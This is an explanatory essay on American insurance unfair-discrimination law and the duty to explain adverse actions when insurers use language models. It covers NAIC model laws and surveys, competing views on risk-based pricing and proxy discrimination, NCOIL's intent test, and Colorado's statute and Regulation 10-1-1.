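# Unfair discrimination law and the duty to explain when insurers decide with language models

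## Insurance decisions, unfair discrimination and the use of language models

Unfair discrimination, in American insurance law, is the offence of treating people of the same risk differently. In the ordinary sense of the word, insurers discriminate all the time. A company that charged smokers and non-smokers the same price for life cover would lose its non-smokers to cheaper rivals and keep the smokers, whose early deaths it had not priced for. State law therefore leaves insurers free to distinguish between people by risk, and forbids distinctions that the risk does not support. Some states have widened the offence to cover effects on protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which a law restricts different treatment. (Restricts, not always bans: most states let life insurers charge men and women different prices.)

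State law also often requires an insurer to explain why it refused to insure someone, charged them more or denied their claim. Both rules developed around human underwriters and printed rate tables. Insurers now also use language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write free text. These models review applications, medical notes and claim files, and some recommend decisions and give written reasons.

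### Underwriting, rating and claims handling

Underwriting is the decision whether to insure someone and on what terms. A life insurance underwriter reads the application, the applicant's medical records and often reports bought from data companies, then assigns the applicant to a risk class or refuses coverage. Rating sets a price based on that class. After a loss, claims handling begins, and an adjuster works out whether the policy covers the loss and how much the insurer owes. Health insurers make many such decisions through prior authorization, in which a doctor must ask the insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

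Blier-Wong observed in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) that at underwriting, the insurer sets premiums and coverage before it knows whether a claim will occur or how large it will be. Nobody can check a single refusal against its outcome, because the insurer has no claims record for an applicant it never covered. A denied claim is easier to examine because there is an actual event to look at, such as a burst pipe or an injury.

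An adverse action is a refusal, cancellation, higher price or reduced cover that triggers a duty to notify the consumer. If a homeowners insurer raises a premium because of something in a credit report, it must notify the customer, though the required contents of the notice vary by statute. Claim denials fall under separate claims settlement rules, which have their own duty to explain.

### State regulation and the NAIC

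The states regulate insurance largely for historical reasons. In 1869 the US Supreme Court held that an insurance policy was not interstate commerce, which left regulation to the states. The Court reversed itself in 1944. In response, Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act in 1945, which keeps insurance regulation with the states. Under the Act, a federal statute can override a state insurance law only if the statute specifically relates to insurance. Some federal laws still apply to insurers. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, name the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the federal laws on medical and financial privacy as complements to the state rules.

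Each state has an insurance department, led by a commissioner or similar official, that licenses insurers, monitors their solvency and inspects how they treat consumers through market conduct examinations. The chief regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which they set standards, review one another's work and coordinate oversight (NAIC, 2025).

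The NAIC cannot pass a law, license an insurer or fine one. It writes model laws and bulletins, which bind nobody until a state acts on them. Hilton (2026) writes in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* that the NAIC's December 2023 model bulletin on insurers' use of AI "carries no authority" of its own. About half the states had adopted it in full or in part by the spring of 2026. The NAIC's surveys also depend on state powers. For NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, sixteen states demanded answers from insurers under their own market conduct authority, and NAIC staff analysed them. Those states agreed not to use the answers to judge whether a company had complied with the law, which probably made the replies franker but means that nobody has audited them.

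### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and proxy discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. An auto insurer commits it by quoting a driver a higher price because she is Black, regardless of the insurer's loss statistics.

Disparate impact requires no such motive. It occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. Suppose a homeowners insurer refuses to insure any house worth less than $150,000 because small policies cost too much to administer. If Black families in its territory are more likely than white families to own such houses, the insurer will turn away a larger share of Black families.

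Proxy discrimination is discrimination through a neutral factor that stands in for a protected trait. For example, an auto insurer might charge more to drivers who choose the Spanish version of its website. The language setting does not cause crashes, but it sorts customers by ethnic origin fairly well. Definitions differ on what else an accuser must show. Some require that the insurer intended the substitution. Others require that the factor predict losses only because it tracks the trait, and the loosest require only a strong correlation between the two.

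Unfair discrimination in its traditional sense is a separate test from all of these, because it depends only on risk and cost. If cheap houses really do cost more to insure for each dollar of premium, the $150,000 rule might pass that test and still have a disparate impact. Much of the disagreement over AI in insurance is about which of those two findings should take priority.

### How a language model differs from a scoring formula

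A scoring formula combines a fixed list of facts using fixed weights. For example, a hypothetical auto insurer starts with a base premium of $800, multiplies it by 1.20 for a driver under 25 and by 0.90 for a car kept in a garage, and charges $864. Insurers commonly estimate such multipliers with a generalized linear model, a statistical method that relates each variable to expected losses. The same inputs always give the same premium, and an examiner can see how much each factor counted, change one and recompute.

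A language model processes an insurance file largely as written, including the typed application, the doctor's abbreviations and an adjuster's remark about the state of the kitchen. It has no fixed list of factors. Training fitted its numerical parameters, often billions of them, to predict text, and no single one is the weight of a missed appointment or a postal code. Anything in the text, such as a name, a school or a turn of phrase, can influence the answer without anyone having decided that it should count.

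The answer is also text, and it can vary. A language model writes one fragment at a time, and the software around it usually picks each fragment by a weighted draw from the likely continuations. The same request can therefore produce different answers, as Blier-Wong notes, and the text can be grammatically convincing but contain invented facts, a fault known as hallucination. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, warned state regulators in August 2026 that a vendor's change can also affect how a system behaves, even if the insurer changes nothing.

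Insurers accept this because formulas leave out useful information. In Blier-Wong's example, an adjuster may note that an injury is getting worse months before payments on the claim increase. A formula that uses only payment amounts misses this, but a language model that reads the notes may detect it.

Language models can work together with conventional pricing models. Blier-Wong describes language models that extract fields such as injury type or roof age from free text for a conventional pricing model to use. The pricing formula remains open to inspection, but its inputs now depend on how a person or model interpreted a document. A claimant's description of pain, a medical diagnosis and an adjuster's assessment are different kinds of evidence. If the language model records all of them as a confirmed diagnosis, the record won't show whether a clinician verified the injury.

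An insurer can also convert the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that encodes its meaning, and feed those numbers into the formula. An embedding is easier to reproduce than generated text, but a single number in it may have no meaning that anyone can name. An insurer that prices on embeddings therefore cannot explain in plain words which factors it is using, even though the formula's weights are fixed.

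### Models that summarise, recommend or decide

How much a language model matters to a consumer depends on how the insurer uses it. State regulators are testing a questionnaire for examiners, and the draft the NAIC circulated in August 2026 defines three levels. "Support" covers a system that provides information without suggesting a decision. "Augmentation" covers one that suggests an answer to a human, who then decides. "Automation" means no human intervenes. An insurer can use the same model at any of these levels. Often the only difference is whether the insurer's instructions ask for a summary of the medical records, a summary with a recommendation, or a result that goes straight into the policy system.

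The draft treats augmentation and automation, but not support, as having a direct impact on consumers. This distinction helps an examiner with limited time, but it is less reliable for language models than for older tools. Suppose a physician writes that a patient stopped taking a blood-pressure drug on medical advice, and a model's summary includes only the fact that the patient stopped. The model has made no recommendation, but an underwriter who reads the summary instead of forty pages of notes will decide without knowing about the medical advice.

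Imsirovic made a related point about people who check a model's work. When a system extracts facts from medical records for underwriting or prepares summaries for claims adjusters, the reviewer needs to know the file well enough to question the output and have the time and authority to overrule it. An insurer can truthfully report a human in the loop at every stage even if those reviewers lack the knowledge, time or authority they need.

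### How far insurers use AI

The NAIC has surveyed four lines of insurance, and Cole and colleagues collected the results. Both the overall figures and the percentages for each function count an insurer if it uses AI, plans to use it or is exploring it.

| Line | Survey year | Insurers | Use, plan or explore AI | In underwriting | In rating or pricing | In claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 31% | 40% | 80% |
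| Homeowners | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 62% | 46% | 60% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | inconsistent | 40% | not given |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 92% | not given | 63% | 54% |

The 84 percent that Cole and colleagues print for health insurers covers only those already using AI, 78 companies out of 93 according to the NAIC's own report. Another eight were planning or exploring its use, which gives the 92 percent in the NAIC's New York testimony. For life insurers, Cole and colleagues list 121 under underwriting, but count only 94 as using, planning or exploring AI at all. These numbers cannot both be counts of companies on the same basis, so the survey is weak evidence about the use of AI in underwriting, the function that most directly affects people applying for life insurance.

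The auto survey also predates ChatGPT. The life and health surveys count generalized linear models as machine learning, so an insurer could answer yes just because it uses a method that actuaries have relied on for decades.

The health survey is more useful on language models because it asked which techniques insurers use for which job. Among the 76 insurers that sell individual major medical policies, language models made up 49 of 442 reported uses, or 11 percent. Of these, nine were in sales and marketing, nine in managing care and its quality, seven in prior authorization, two in deciding claims, and none in pricing and plan design. Insurers had to reply by January 2025, so these counts are nearly two years old and today's are very likely higher.

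Of the same 76 companies, 52 used, planned to use or were exploring AI of any kind to review prior authorization requests for approval, but only nine reported the same for denial, and four of those had a system in production. One insurer explained that its model either approves a request automatically or passes it to a human, and never denies one. Such a model still sorts patients, because those whose requests it does not approve wait longer and face a reviewer who can refuse.

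The survey also asked what share of each company's AI algorithms, excluding generalized linear models, run without human intervention. Of 84 answers, 54 were zero and another 27 were 5 percent or less. Augmentation, in which an algorithm suggests an answer to a human, was far more common, with 57 companies saying that at least some of their algorithms work this way. These answers count algorithms rather than decisions, and one automated algorithm may handle more decisions than all the others combined.

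Evidence from 2026 is more limited but more current, and much of it concerns generative AI, which produces new content and includes conversational language models. Imsirovic told the regulators that insurers mostly use it in underwriting to turn free text into structured data, and in claims to write summaries for adjusters. Systems that act on their own were mostly in early pilots. Imsirovic based this account largely on conversations with companies and had not seen much documentation to support them.

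Reports on life insurance suggest that carriers are adopting AI in underwriting to varying degrees. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI and life insurance*, Michael Niemerg of the actuarial firm Milliman told an industry conference that carriers were "still very much experimenting" with AI in underwriting, while summarizing medical records had become a common use. Lisay's *AI adoption accelerates in life insurance underwriting* describes a 2026 survey of more than 100 underwriting and insurance executives by the insurer Pacific Life. About 20 percent said that AI was fully part of their daily work, and another 24 percent used it regularly to support decisions. *AI and Life Underwriting in Transition* (Poon Affat, 2026), which drew on an expert panel for the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, found that AI had real value, but that it varied between carriers. These figures do not show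 how many life insurers let a language model recommend a refusal.

### An invented case

In an invented case, a 46-year-old applies for a $500,000 term life policy, which pays that sum if the insured person dies within a set number of years. The file contains the application, a physician's notes and a report, bought by the insurer from a data company, that shows the applicant's address history and a civil judgment. A language model reads the file and recommends refusal for "unstable circumstances and doubtful adherence to treatment". A human underwriter makes the final decision, so this is what the NAIC calls augmentation. If the underwriter agrees with the recommendation, the refusal is an adverse action.

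A scoring formula might have assigned points to court judgments and recent moves, and the person who chose those points could have defended the choice. Here nobody set how much either should count. The model produced the phrase "unstable circumstances", which could rest on the addresses, the judgment, both, or a remark about a divorce in the physician's notes. "Doubtful adherence" could refer to a record of unfilled prescriptions or to one cancelled appointment.

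The file doesn't record race, but it lists addresses, which predict race fairly well in much of the United States. People who move often or lose civil cases may die younger than others with the same medical history, but the model's recommendation cites no mortality data, which could settle the question.

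## The view that a price or refusal justified by risk is fair

Mortality data would settle the invented case only for someone who thinks fairness in insurance depends on risk. Trade associations for life and property insurers hold this view, as do many actuaries and some state legislators. They think an insurer treats people fairly when it charges them in line with the losses it expects from them. If one racial group then pays more on average, they believe the insurer has done nothing wrong unless a legislature has banned the factor it used. In *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and Risk-Based Pricing*, Klarkowski (2025) defended this view on behalf of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), whose members sell property and casualty insurance. Klarkowski wrote that fairness is about "the effort to match price to risk".

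### What the model laws forbid

Most states modelled their unfair discrimination statutes on NAIC texts, whose wording favours this view. Section 4(G) of the NAIC's *Unfair Trade Practices Act* (model #880, 2021) forbids a life insurer to discriminate unfairly between people "of the same class and equal expectation of life" in its rates, benefits or policy terms. For health insurance, the comparison is between people of the same class and "essentially the same hazard". A smoker and a non-smoker of the same age do not have an equal expectation of life, so the insurer may charge them different prices.

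Property insurers may not refuse or cancel cover solely because of a building's location, unless they are applying sound underwriting and actuarial principles to actual or "reasonably anticipated" losses. Because anticipated losses count, an insurer new to a flood zone does not need ten years of its own claims to decline a house there.

#880 offers the invented life applicant less than it seems to. The life clause covers rates and terms but does not mention refusals. A separate clause forbids refusals because of sex, marital status, race, religion or national origin. An applicant refused for "unstable circumstances" would therefore struggle to use the life clause, although one charged more for the same reason could try. Under Section 3, a practice breaks the act only if the insurer commits it flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the law, or so often that it amounts to a general business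 practice. A language model that reads every application could quickly reach that frequency, which one careless underwriter might never reach.

Property and casualty prices come under other models, including the Property and Casualty Model Rating Law (#1780), written for states where a regulator must approve rates before an insurer uses them. It forbids rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory and, in the clause Klarkowski quotes, any risk classification based on "race, creed, national origin, or the religion of the insured". The NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) explains that #1780 leaves the meaning of "unfairly discriminatory" to regulation, while two related models, #1775 and #1776, define it. Under those two, a price difference is unfair if it does not "reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses", with some allowance for what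 is practical. Nebraska's definition, in the *2023 Nebraska Revised Statutes* (2023), is nearly identical.

An insurer justifies a price difference actuarially by showing a matching difference in expected costs. Under the Casualty Actuarial Society's ratemaking principles, which the white paper reproduces, a rate passes this test if it is a sound estimate of all the costs the insurer can expect from taking on an individual risk.

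### Why equal premiums would be unfair

Suppose an auto insurer expects $400 a year in claims from one driver and $600 from another. It adds 25 percent of expected claims for expenses and profit, so the premiums are $500 and $750. Each driver pays $1.25 per dollar of expected claims. If the insurer charged both $625 instead, the lower-risk driver would pay $1.56 per dollar and the other $1.04. Holders of this view call the equal price unfair because it makes one driver pay part of the other's costs. Klarkowski adds that such a subsidy depends on risk rather than wealth, so a careful driver on a low income may pay for a rich driver who crashes.

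The equal price is also hard to sustain because of adverse selection, the tendency of insurance to attract the people most likely to claim when its price does not reflect their risk. Suppose the insurer has 100 drivers of each kind and a rival offers the lower-risk drivers $500. If half of the lower-risk drivers leave, average expected claims rise from $500 to $533, and the insurer must charge $667. That drives out more of them. Once they have all gone, the price is $750, the same as the higher-risk drivers would have paid if prices had reflected risk, and the insurer has lost half its customers. This has happened in life insurance. Shapo (2020), in *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law*, cites an actuarial standard that mentions the failure of nineteenth-century societies selling life cover at rates that ignored age.

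Writing for the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), Melchert (2020) pointed out that nobody has to buy life insurance and that a life insurer gets one chance to assess a risk it may carry for 30 or 40 years. It cannot raise the premium later if the customer's health declines. Rickard (2026), also for the ACLI, used the same reasoning to defend insurers' access to genetic information, arguing that applicants who know something about their life expectancy that the insurer does not can buy cover at a price too low for their risk.

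The argument is weaker for insurance that people must buy. State law requires most drivers to have auto insurance, and mortgage lenders require homeowners insurance. If a rule stops every insurer in the state from using a factor, the lower-risk driver can't switch to a rival that charges $500. That driver still subsidizes higher-risk drivers, but is much less likely to drop out and drive up premiums for those who remain. Several states forbid auto insurers to price by sex, and insurers still sell auto insurance there.

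The risk standard also restrains insurers. By 2015 some insurers were using consumer data to estimate how far they could raise a premium before the customer left, a practice known as price optimization. If the $500 driver paid $560 because she never compares quotes, the extra $60 would not reflect her risk. The Consumer Federation of America attacked the practice as unfairly discriminatory for that reason. The NAIC's white paper left policy decisions to each state but recommended that rates be based on cost, while noting that regulators accept some departures from cost-based rates.

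### Traits that states ban even where they predict loss

Shapo, an insurance lawyer and former regulator, describes state law as having two steps. Cost-based pricing is the general rule. Legislatures then make exceptions for particular traits when they decide that the social harm of using them outweighs their predictive value. According to Shapo, "there is no third step" that makes a neutral factor unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group more than others.

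Shapo traces the general rule to Congress. The McCarran-Ferguson Act made federal antitrust laws apply to insurance wherever a state failed to regulate it. One of those laws, the Robinson-Patman Act, forbids sellers to charge buyers different prices for the same goods unless costs differ. The states passed rating laws to prevent the Robinson-Patman Act from applying to insurance.

The general rule already forbids using traits that predict nothing, so the exceptions would be pointless if they covered only those traits. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) gives the example of intimate partner violence. Insurers often turned victims away because victims really were at greater risk of death, injury or property damage, and many states banned the practice anyway. According to the Insurance Council of Texas, the state forbids insurers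 to refuse cover or charge more because of race, color, religion or national origin, and restricts the use of age, gender, marital status and location. Health insurance rules depart furthest from pricing by risk. Under the federal Affordable Care Act, insurers may vary premiums for individual cover only by family size, area, age and smoking.

The NAIC's public explanation, *Race and Insurance*, merges the two steps by defining unfair discrimination as using factors that "are not actuarially justified and are socially or legally unacceptable". Read literally, this definition covers only factors that fail both tests, so it would permit an insurer to price by race if race predicted loss, which #1780 forbids.

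### NCOIL's definition of proxy discrimination

Legislators who hold this view have accepted one further restriction. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organisation of state lawmakers that writes model laws, added a definition of proxy discrimination to one of them in 2021 and re-adopted it in July 2026. NCOIL's *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026) defines the term as "the intentional substitution of a neutral factor" for one based on race, color, creed, national origin or sexual orientation. The definition also requires the insurer to act "for the purpose of discriminating against a consumer", to deny that person insurance or a better rate. Despite the act's title, its ban covers all kinds of insurance, and it applies even to rates that the insurer can justify actuarially. An insurer that picks a factor to keep Black customers away therefore cannot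 defend itself by showing that the factor predicts loss.

The intent requirement narrows the definition a great deal. The definition applies to the auto insurer that charges more to drivers who use the Spanish version of its website if a manager chose the language setting to deter Latino drivers. It does not apply if software found the pattern in claims data and nobody asked why it was there, even if the pattern exists only because the setting tracks ethnic origin. An accuser needs evidence of somebody's purpose, such as an email. The definition also omits sex, disability and genetic traits.

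The model's enforcement provisions may further narrow its ban on proxy discrimination. NCOIL presumes that an insurance market is competitive. In a competitive market, the commissioner may disapprove a rate as unfairly discriminatory only under a paragraph about classifying risks by race, color, creed or national origin, and the ban on proxy discrimination is in a different paragraph. A commissioner could argue that deliberately using a proxy for race amounts to classifying by race, but the text does not settle this. The argument also would not cover sexual orientation, which the paragraph does not list.

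Shapo, commenting on the draft in 2020, thought no definition was needed because nobody had shown that insurers did this, but called the intent test a reasonable starting point.

### The objection that a factor can predict loss because it tracks race

NCOIL had heard a broader definition of proxy discrimination before it chose its own. In *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, slides prepared for the council in December, Prince (2020) left out intent and asked where a factor's predictive power comes from. Prince and Schwarcz had argued that year that an insurer engages in proxy discrimination when a neutral practice harms a protected group and is useful to the insurer at least partly because it does so. This can happen without anyone's knowledge.

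In an invented example, drivers in group A cost an insurer $700 a year in claims, and drivers in group B cost $300. Moving house does not affect anyone's driving, but drivers in group A move more often. The insurer does not know which group each driver belongs to.

| | Share from group A | Share from group B | Average expected claims | Premium with 25% loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved recently | 75% | 25% | $600 | $750 |
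| Did not move | 25% | 75% | $400 | $500 |

The loss data support premiums of $750 and $500, the same as in the earlier example. But a driver from group B who has just moved costs the insurer $300 and pays $750, while a driver from group A who has not moved costs $700 and pays $500. To detect this, Prince and Schwarcz propose adding the protected trait to the statistical model and checking whether the factor still predicts loss. In this example, moving would no longer predict loss.

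Proxy discrimination is narrower than disparate impact. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for cancer risk. The higher price would fall mainly on Black applicants, but membership would probably predict claims because it correlates with genes. The insurer would be using a proxy for genetic information and probably not for race.

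Prince and Schwarcz think removing obvious proxies does not solve the problem, because software trained to predict losses will find less obvious ones. How long proxies remain useful depends on why the trait predicts loss. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the illness, so software without genetic data will keep using traces of the gene, such as visits to a support group's website. Sex predicts car crashes largely because it tracks how carefully people drive, so insurers that record sudden braking have less need for a proxy for sex. Prince and Schwarcz expect race to remain predictive of many outcomes because the circumstances behind the correlation are often hard to measure.

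One reply is that a test based on why a factor predicts loss would rule out ordinary rating factors. The American Academy of Actuaries told the NAIC in 2002 that past accidents do not cause future ones, yet drivers who have had accidents are more likely to have more. Shapo cites a 1983 Florida decision in which an appeals court rejected the state's attempt to ban factors that had no causal link to losses. This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof of cause, but Prince and Schwarcz's test requires only that the factor keep its predictive power once the model includes race. To apply that test, an insurer needs data on race, which insurers do not collect or use, according to APCIA's *The Fairest Way to Reduce Insurance Costs Is to Decrease Crashes*.

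Shapo also cites a Missouri regulator's study which found that higher payouts seemed to account entirely for higher rates in urban areas. This counters the accusation that insurers overcharge minority neighbourhoods relative to risk, but not Prince and Schwarcz's objection, which applies even where prices match payouts exactly, as they do in the table. Some evidence for the other side is also incomplete. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing* describes work by O'Neil in which racial gaps in auto premiums often remained after accounting for age, vehicle type and gender. Controlling for those three factors does not show whether differences in claims explain the remaining gaps.

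The trade associations' broader case is about who should decide, and by what standard. Shapo wants legislatures to ban factors one at a time after studying them, because an open-ended test of effects would leave every rating factor in doubt. In a joint letter, ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, and NAMIC (2025), the trade associations for most of the industry, told NCOIL that existing law already applies "regardless of the tool used" and that a model law on AI was premature. When the NAIC was finishing its model bulletin in 2023, Klarkowski objected that the word "bias" created a standard "not tethered to the bulletin's governing laws", as Hilton (2023), in *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*, reported. Iowa's commissioner suggested dropping the word because regulators had no agreement on what it meant. The ACLI's Brian Bayerle called Colorado's draft rule for life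 insurers "extremely prescriptive" and apparently unworkable, according to Morelli (2023), in *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. (The Colorado statute behind that rule, which looks partly at outcomes, came a year after Shapo wrote that no state law did.)

The call for clear rules is reasonable, since an insurer has to know what it may charge before it sells a policy. But banning factors one at a time requires a list of factors, and a language model reading free text does not have one.

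Actuaries are also less united than the trade associations. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Potential Bias in Marketing and Underwriting Practices in Property and Casualty Insurance* (2026) still defines unfair discrimination as different treatment without actuarial justification, and cautions that a difference in outcomes does not necessarily indicate bias. But it urges pricing actuaries to test for both proxy discrimination and disproportionate impact.

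### Whether the defence covers a language model

A conventional rating factor is usually supported by loss data. For example, drivers with the lowest tenth of credit-based insurance scores have twice as many collision claims as those with the highest tenth, according to NAIC data cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *Triple-I's Issues Brief Explains Benefits, Addresses Misconceptions of Risk-Based Pricing in Insurance*. When a language model reads a physician's note and writes "doubtful adherence to treatment", there may be no loss data for the people it describes that way.

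The industry's own position, as Klarkowski stated it in 2025, is that the data points insurers use must be actuarially sound whether AI or a human does the work (Hilton, 2025, in *NAMIC*). Klarkowski also argues in a paper that no single person has a measurable expected loss, so underwriters estimate it from groups. By that reasoning, "doubtful adherence" justifies a higher price only if it identifies a group whose deaths someone can count.

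Insurers can answer that human underwriters have always made judgements of this kind. A federal court held in 1996, in a case Shapo cites, that an insurer may rely on actuarial data or on its "actual or reasonably anticipated experience". If a note records that a diabetic applicant stopped taking insulin, an underwriter does not need a new study to recognise the risk. This supports relying on the medical fact, but the model's phrase may be based on something else, such as one cancelled appointment.

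Actuaries distrust vague criteria even when humans apply them. According to a textbook Shapo quotes, auto underwriters talk about "maturity" and "responsibility", but these are hard to define objectively or apply consistently, so insurers use age and marital status instead. The American Academy of Actuaries gives "pride of ownership" in a home as an example of a criterion open to human bias, and "unstable circumstances" is no more precise.

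A plausible explanation would not be enough either, because a language model can write one for almost anything. In 2020 an NAIC task force advised regulators reviewing rate models to ask for a "rational explanation" of each variable, meaning a plausible account of how it connects to the risk of loss. This can expose a meaningless correlation in a pricing formula, but it is a weak check on a language model.

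The defence works better when the model only extracts facts. If the model reads a roof's age from an inspection report and a conventional formula sets the price, the insurer can point to loss data on old roofs and needs to show only that the model read the report correctly. The defence is irrelevant to claims, because once a pipe has burst, the insurer must decide whether the policy covers the damage, whatever the customer's risk.

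This paragraph is analysis, not settled law. To justify the model's own judgements by risk, an insurer would need to test them against claims experience. It would have to turn phrases such as "doubtful adherence" into fixed categories, then show that the model puts the same file in the same category each time, including after the vendor updates it. It would then need to compare death rates in each category with those among other people of the same age, sex, smoking status and diagnosis. Without that comparison, the label might only identify people with diabetes, whom the insurer already charges more.

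The insurer would need data on a large number of policyholders. Suppose 2,000 policyholders have the label and standard tables predict two deaths per 1,000 a year, or 20 over five years. If 30 die, mortality is 1.5 times the expected level, but with so few deaths the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.1. If the insurer covers other people with that level of risk, even a reliable figure of 1.5 would justify a higher price but not a refusal.

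Refused applicants leave no claims record, so an insurer could run the model on old applications whose outcomes it knows, although these come only from people its underwriters accepted. A life insurer could also look for refused applicants in death records.

A model could pass all these tests and still use a proxy for race, because the label might predict deaths only in the way moving house predicted claims in the table. To rule that out, the insurer would have to repeat the comparison within each racial group.

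## The view that insurers must test outcomes by race

Colorado's legislature, the insurance regulators of Colorado and New York, and many consumer advocates think insurers should have a duty to compare outcomes by race, which the risk standard alone does not impose. In their view, an insurer is responsible if its system disadvantages Black applicants more than differences in risk can explain, even if the insurer never meant to disadvantage them.

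They mainly argue that nobody else can see the harm. A refused applicant knows about one refusal, but finding a racial pattern requires comparing thousands of decisions, and the insurer holds the records. NCOIL's intent test would miss a pattern that nobody intended. The Colorado Consumer Health Initiative's *Consumer Letter in Support for SB21-169* (2021) made a similar point when consumer groups urged Colorado's governor to sign the bill that became the state's statute. It backed action against practices that, "perhaps inadvertently", perpetuate systemic racism.

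The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* deals mainly with external consumer data, such as credit scores or purchasing habits, that supplement or replace traditional underwriting factors. Legislators found that these data vary greatly in accuracy, that some algorithms may lack a sufficient rationale for use in insurance, and that both the data and the algorithms may make insurance less available and affordable to protected groups. They also accepted that such tools could make underwriting and claims simpler and faster. The findings explain the legislature's concern, but they cite no studies and so are not evidence that insurers were causing the harm.

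### The three elements of Colorado's statute

The statute, section 10-3-1104.9 of the Colorado Revised Statutes (*Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources*), took effect in September 2021. It applies to marketing, underwriting, pricing, claims handling, and health insurers' decisions about whether to approve care. It does not apply to title insurance, surety bonds or most commercial policies. The protected traits are race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression.

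Under the statute, unfair discrimination includes using external consumer data, or an algorithm or predictive model that uses them, when three things are true:

1. The data or the model correlates with a protected trait.
2. Using it results in a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait.
3. The negative outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

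None of the three depends on what the insurer intended.

The first element is easy to meet in the invented case. The statute's examples of external data include locations, civil judgments and court records, and the report the insurer bought contains an address history and a civil judgment. The addresses correlate with race. The statute sets no minimum strength for that correlation, so most data about where and how people live would qualify.

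The second element needs evidence from many files, because a single refusal cannot show a disproportionate outcome. Suppose the insurer's model recommends refusing 12 percent of Black applicants and 6 percent of white applicants. The statute does not specify how large the gap must be, but it does require that the use of the data produce the outcome, which raises the question of what to compare the outcome with. If the same model would refuse 9 percent of Black applicants and 6 percent of white applicants without the bought reports, the insurer could argue that only three of the six percentage points count, because the other three come from the medical evidence.

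The third element is whether risk explains the gap. If mortality among people with court judgments and frequent moves exceeds the insurer's normal limit for cover, the insurer can argue that refusing them is reasonable. If their mortality is only slightly above average, a higher price might be reasonable but a refusal would not. The insurer would have to find mortality data to show which is true. The legislature's declaration makes insurers responsible for that work, since they must control for unfair discrimination or otherwise show that their use of the data does not cause it.

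So Colorado's test still depends partly on risk, and on one reading it is more lenient than Prince and Schwarcz's proposed definition. In the earlier example, drivers who have just moved pay $750 and the rest pay $500. If the two groups are the same size, drivers in group A pay an average of $687.50 and drivers in group B $562.50, a gap of $125. Group A's claims are $400 higher on average, so the gap in premiums does not exceed the gap in losses. The insurer would therefore seem to pass, even though moving predicts claims only because it is correlated with group membership.

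A regulator could instead read "reasonable" to require that the factor predict losses for some reason other than group membership, and the insurer would then fail the test. The statute does not define the term, and the two readings lead to opposite results in the clearest case of proxy discrimination.

The statute also does not require insurers to ask anyone's race, and it exempts some information and practices from testing. Life insurers need not test medical, family history, occupational or behavioral information about an individual if it has a direct, actuarially sound relationship to mortality. The exemption does not apply when they test an algorithm that uses this information together with external consumer data. In the invented case, one model reads both the physician's notes and the data company's report, so a test of that model would include the notes. If the insurer used a separate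 model for each document, it might avoid testing the notes. Traditional underwriting practices and long-established ways of settling claims have a similar exemption.

A refused applicant would probably never see the test results. Documents the regulator obtains under the statute are confidential, and nobody can use them as evidence in a private lawsuit, although the commissioner can use them in an official action.

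### Regulation 10-1-1

The legislature left the detailed rules to the insurance commissioner, who heads the Colorado Division of Insurance. According to Government Technology, the Division started with life insurance and planned to move on to private auto and then other lines. Its Regulation 10-1-1 took effect for life insurers in November 2023. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the Division extended the regulation to private passenger auto insurance and health benefit plans in August 2025.

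The current text, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1*, mostly covers how a company supervises its data and models. An insurer that uses external consumer data must set up a framework of policies and controls that can determine whether this use may result in unfair discrimination by race. The board or a board committee must oversee the framework, and senior managers are accountable for the strategy. A working group must include the relevant departments, such as legal, underwriting, actuarial and data science.

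The insurer must also keep an up-to-date inventory, with version control, of its external data sources and the models that use them. Each entry must describe the source or model, its purpose and what it produces. The insurer must explain material changes and monitor whether a model's performance drifts. Version control is particularly useful for language models because vendors update them. In the invented case, an examiner could find out from the inventory which version of the model wrote "unstable circumstances", but not what that version based the phrase on.

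An insurer that buys a model remains responsible for meeting the requirements. The vendor may send documents directly to the Division, which could help if it refuses to show them to the insurer. If a health insurer uses external data, or a model that relies on such data, in deciding to deny or modify a request for care, a health care provider acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible for that decision.

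| | Life insurers | Auto and health insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule took effect | November 14, 2023 | October 15, 2025 |
| Progress report due | June 1, 2024 | December 1, 2025 |
| First annual compliance report due | December 1, 2024 | July 1, 2026 |

An officer must sign the annual report and attest that the company complies, or else submit a corrective action plan. The report may not exceed ten pages, which is short for a large insurer with dozens of models, but the Division can ask for the underlying documents. Sanctions can include civil penalties, orders to stop a practice, and suspension or loss of the insurer's license.

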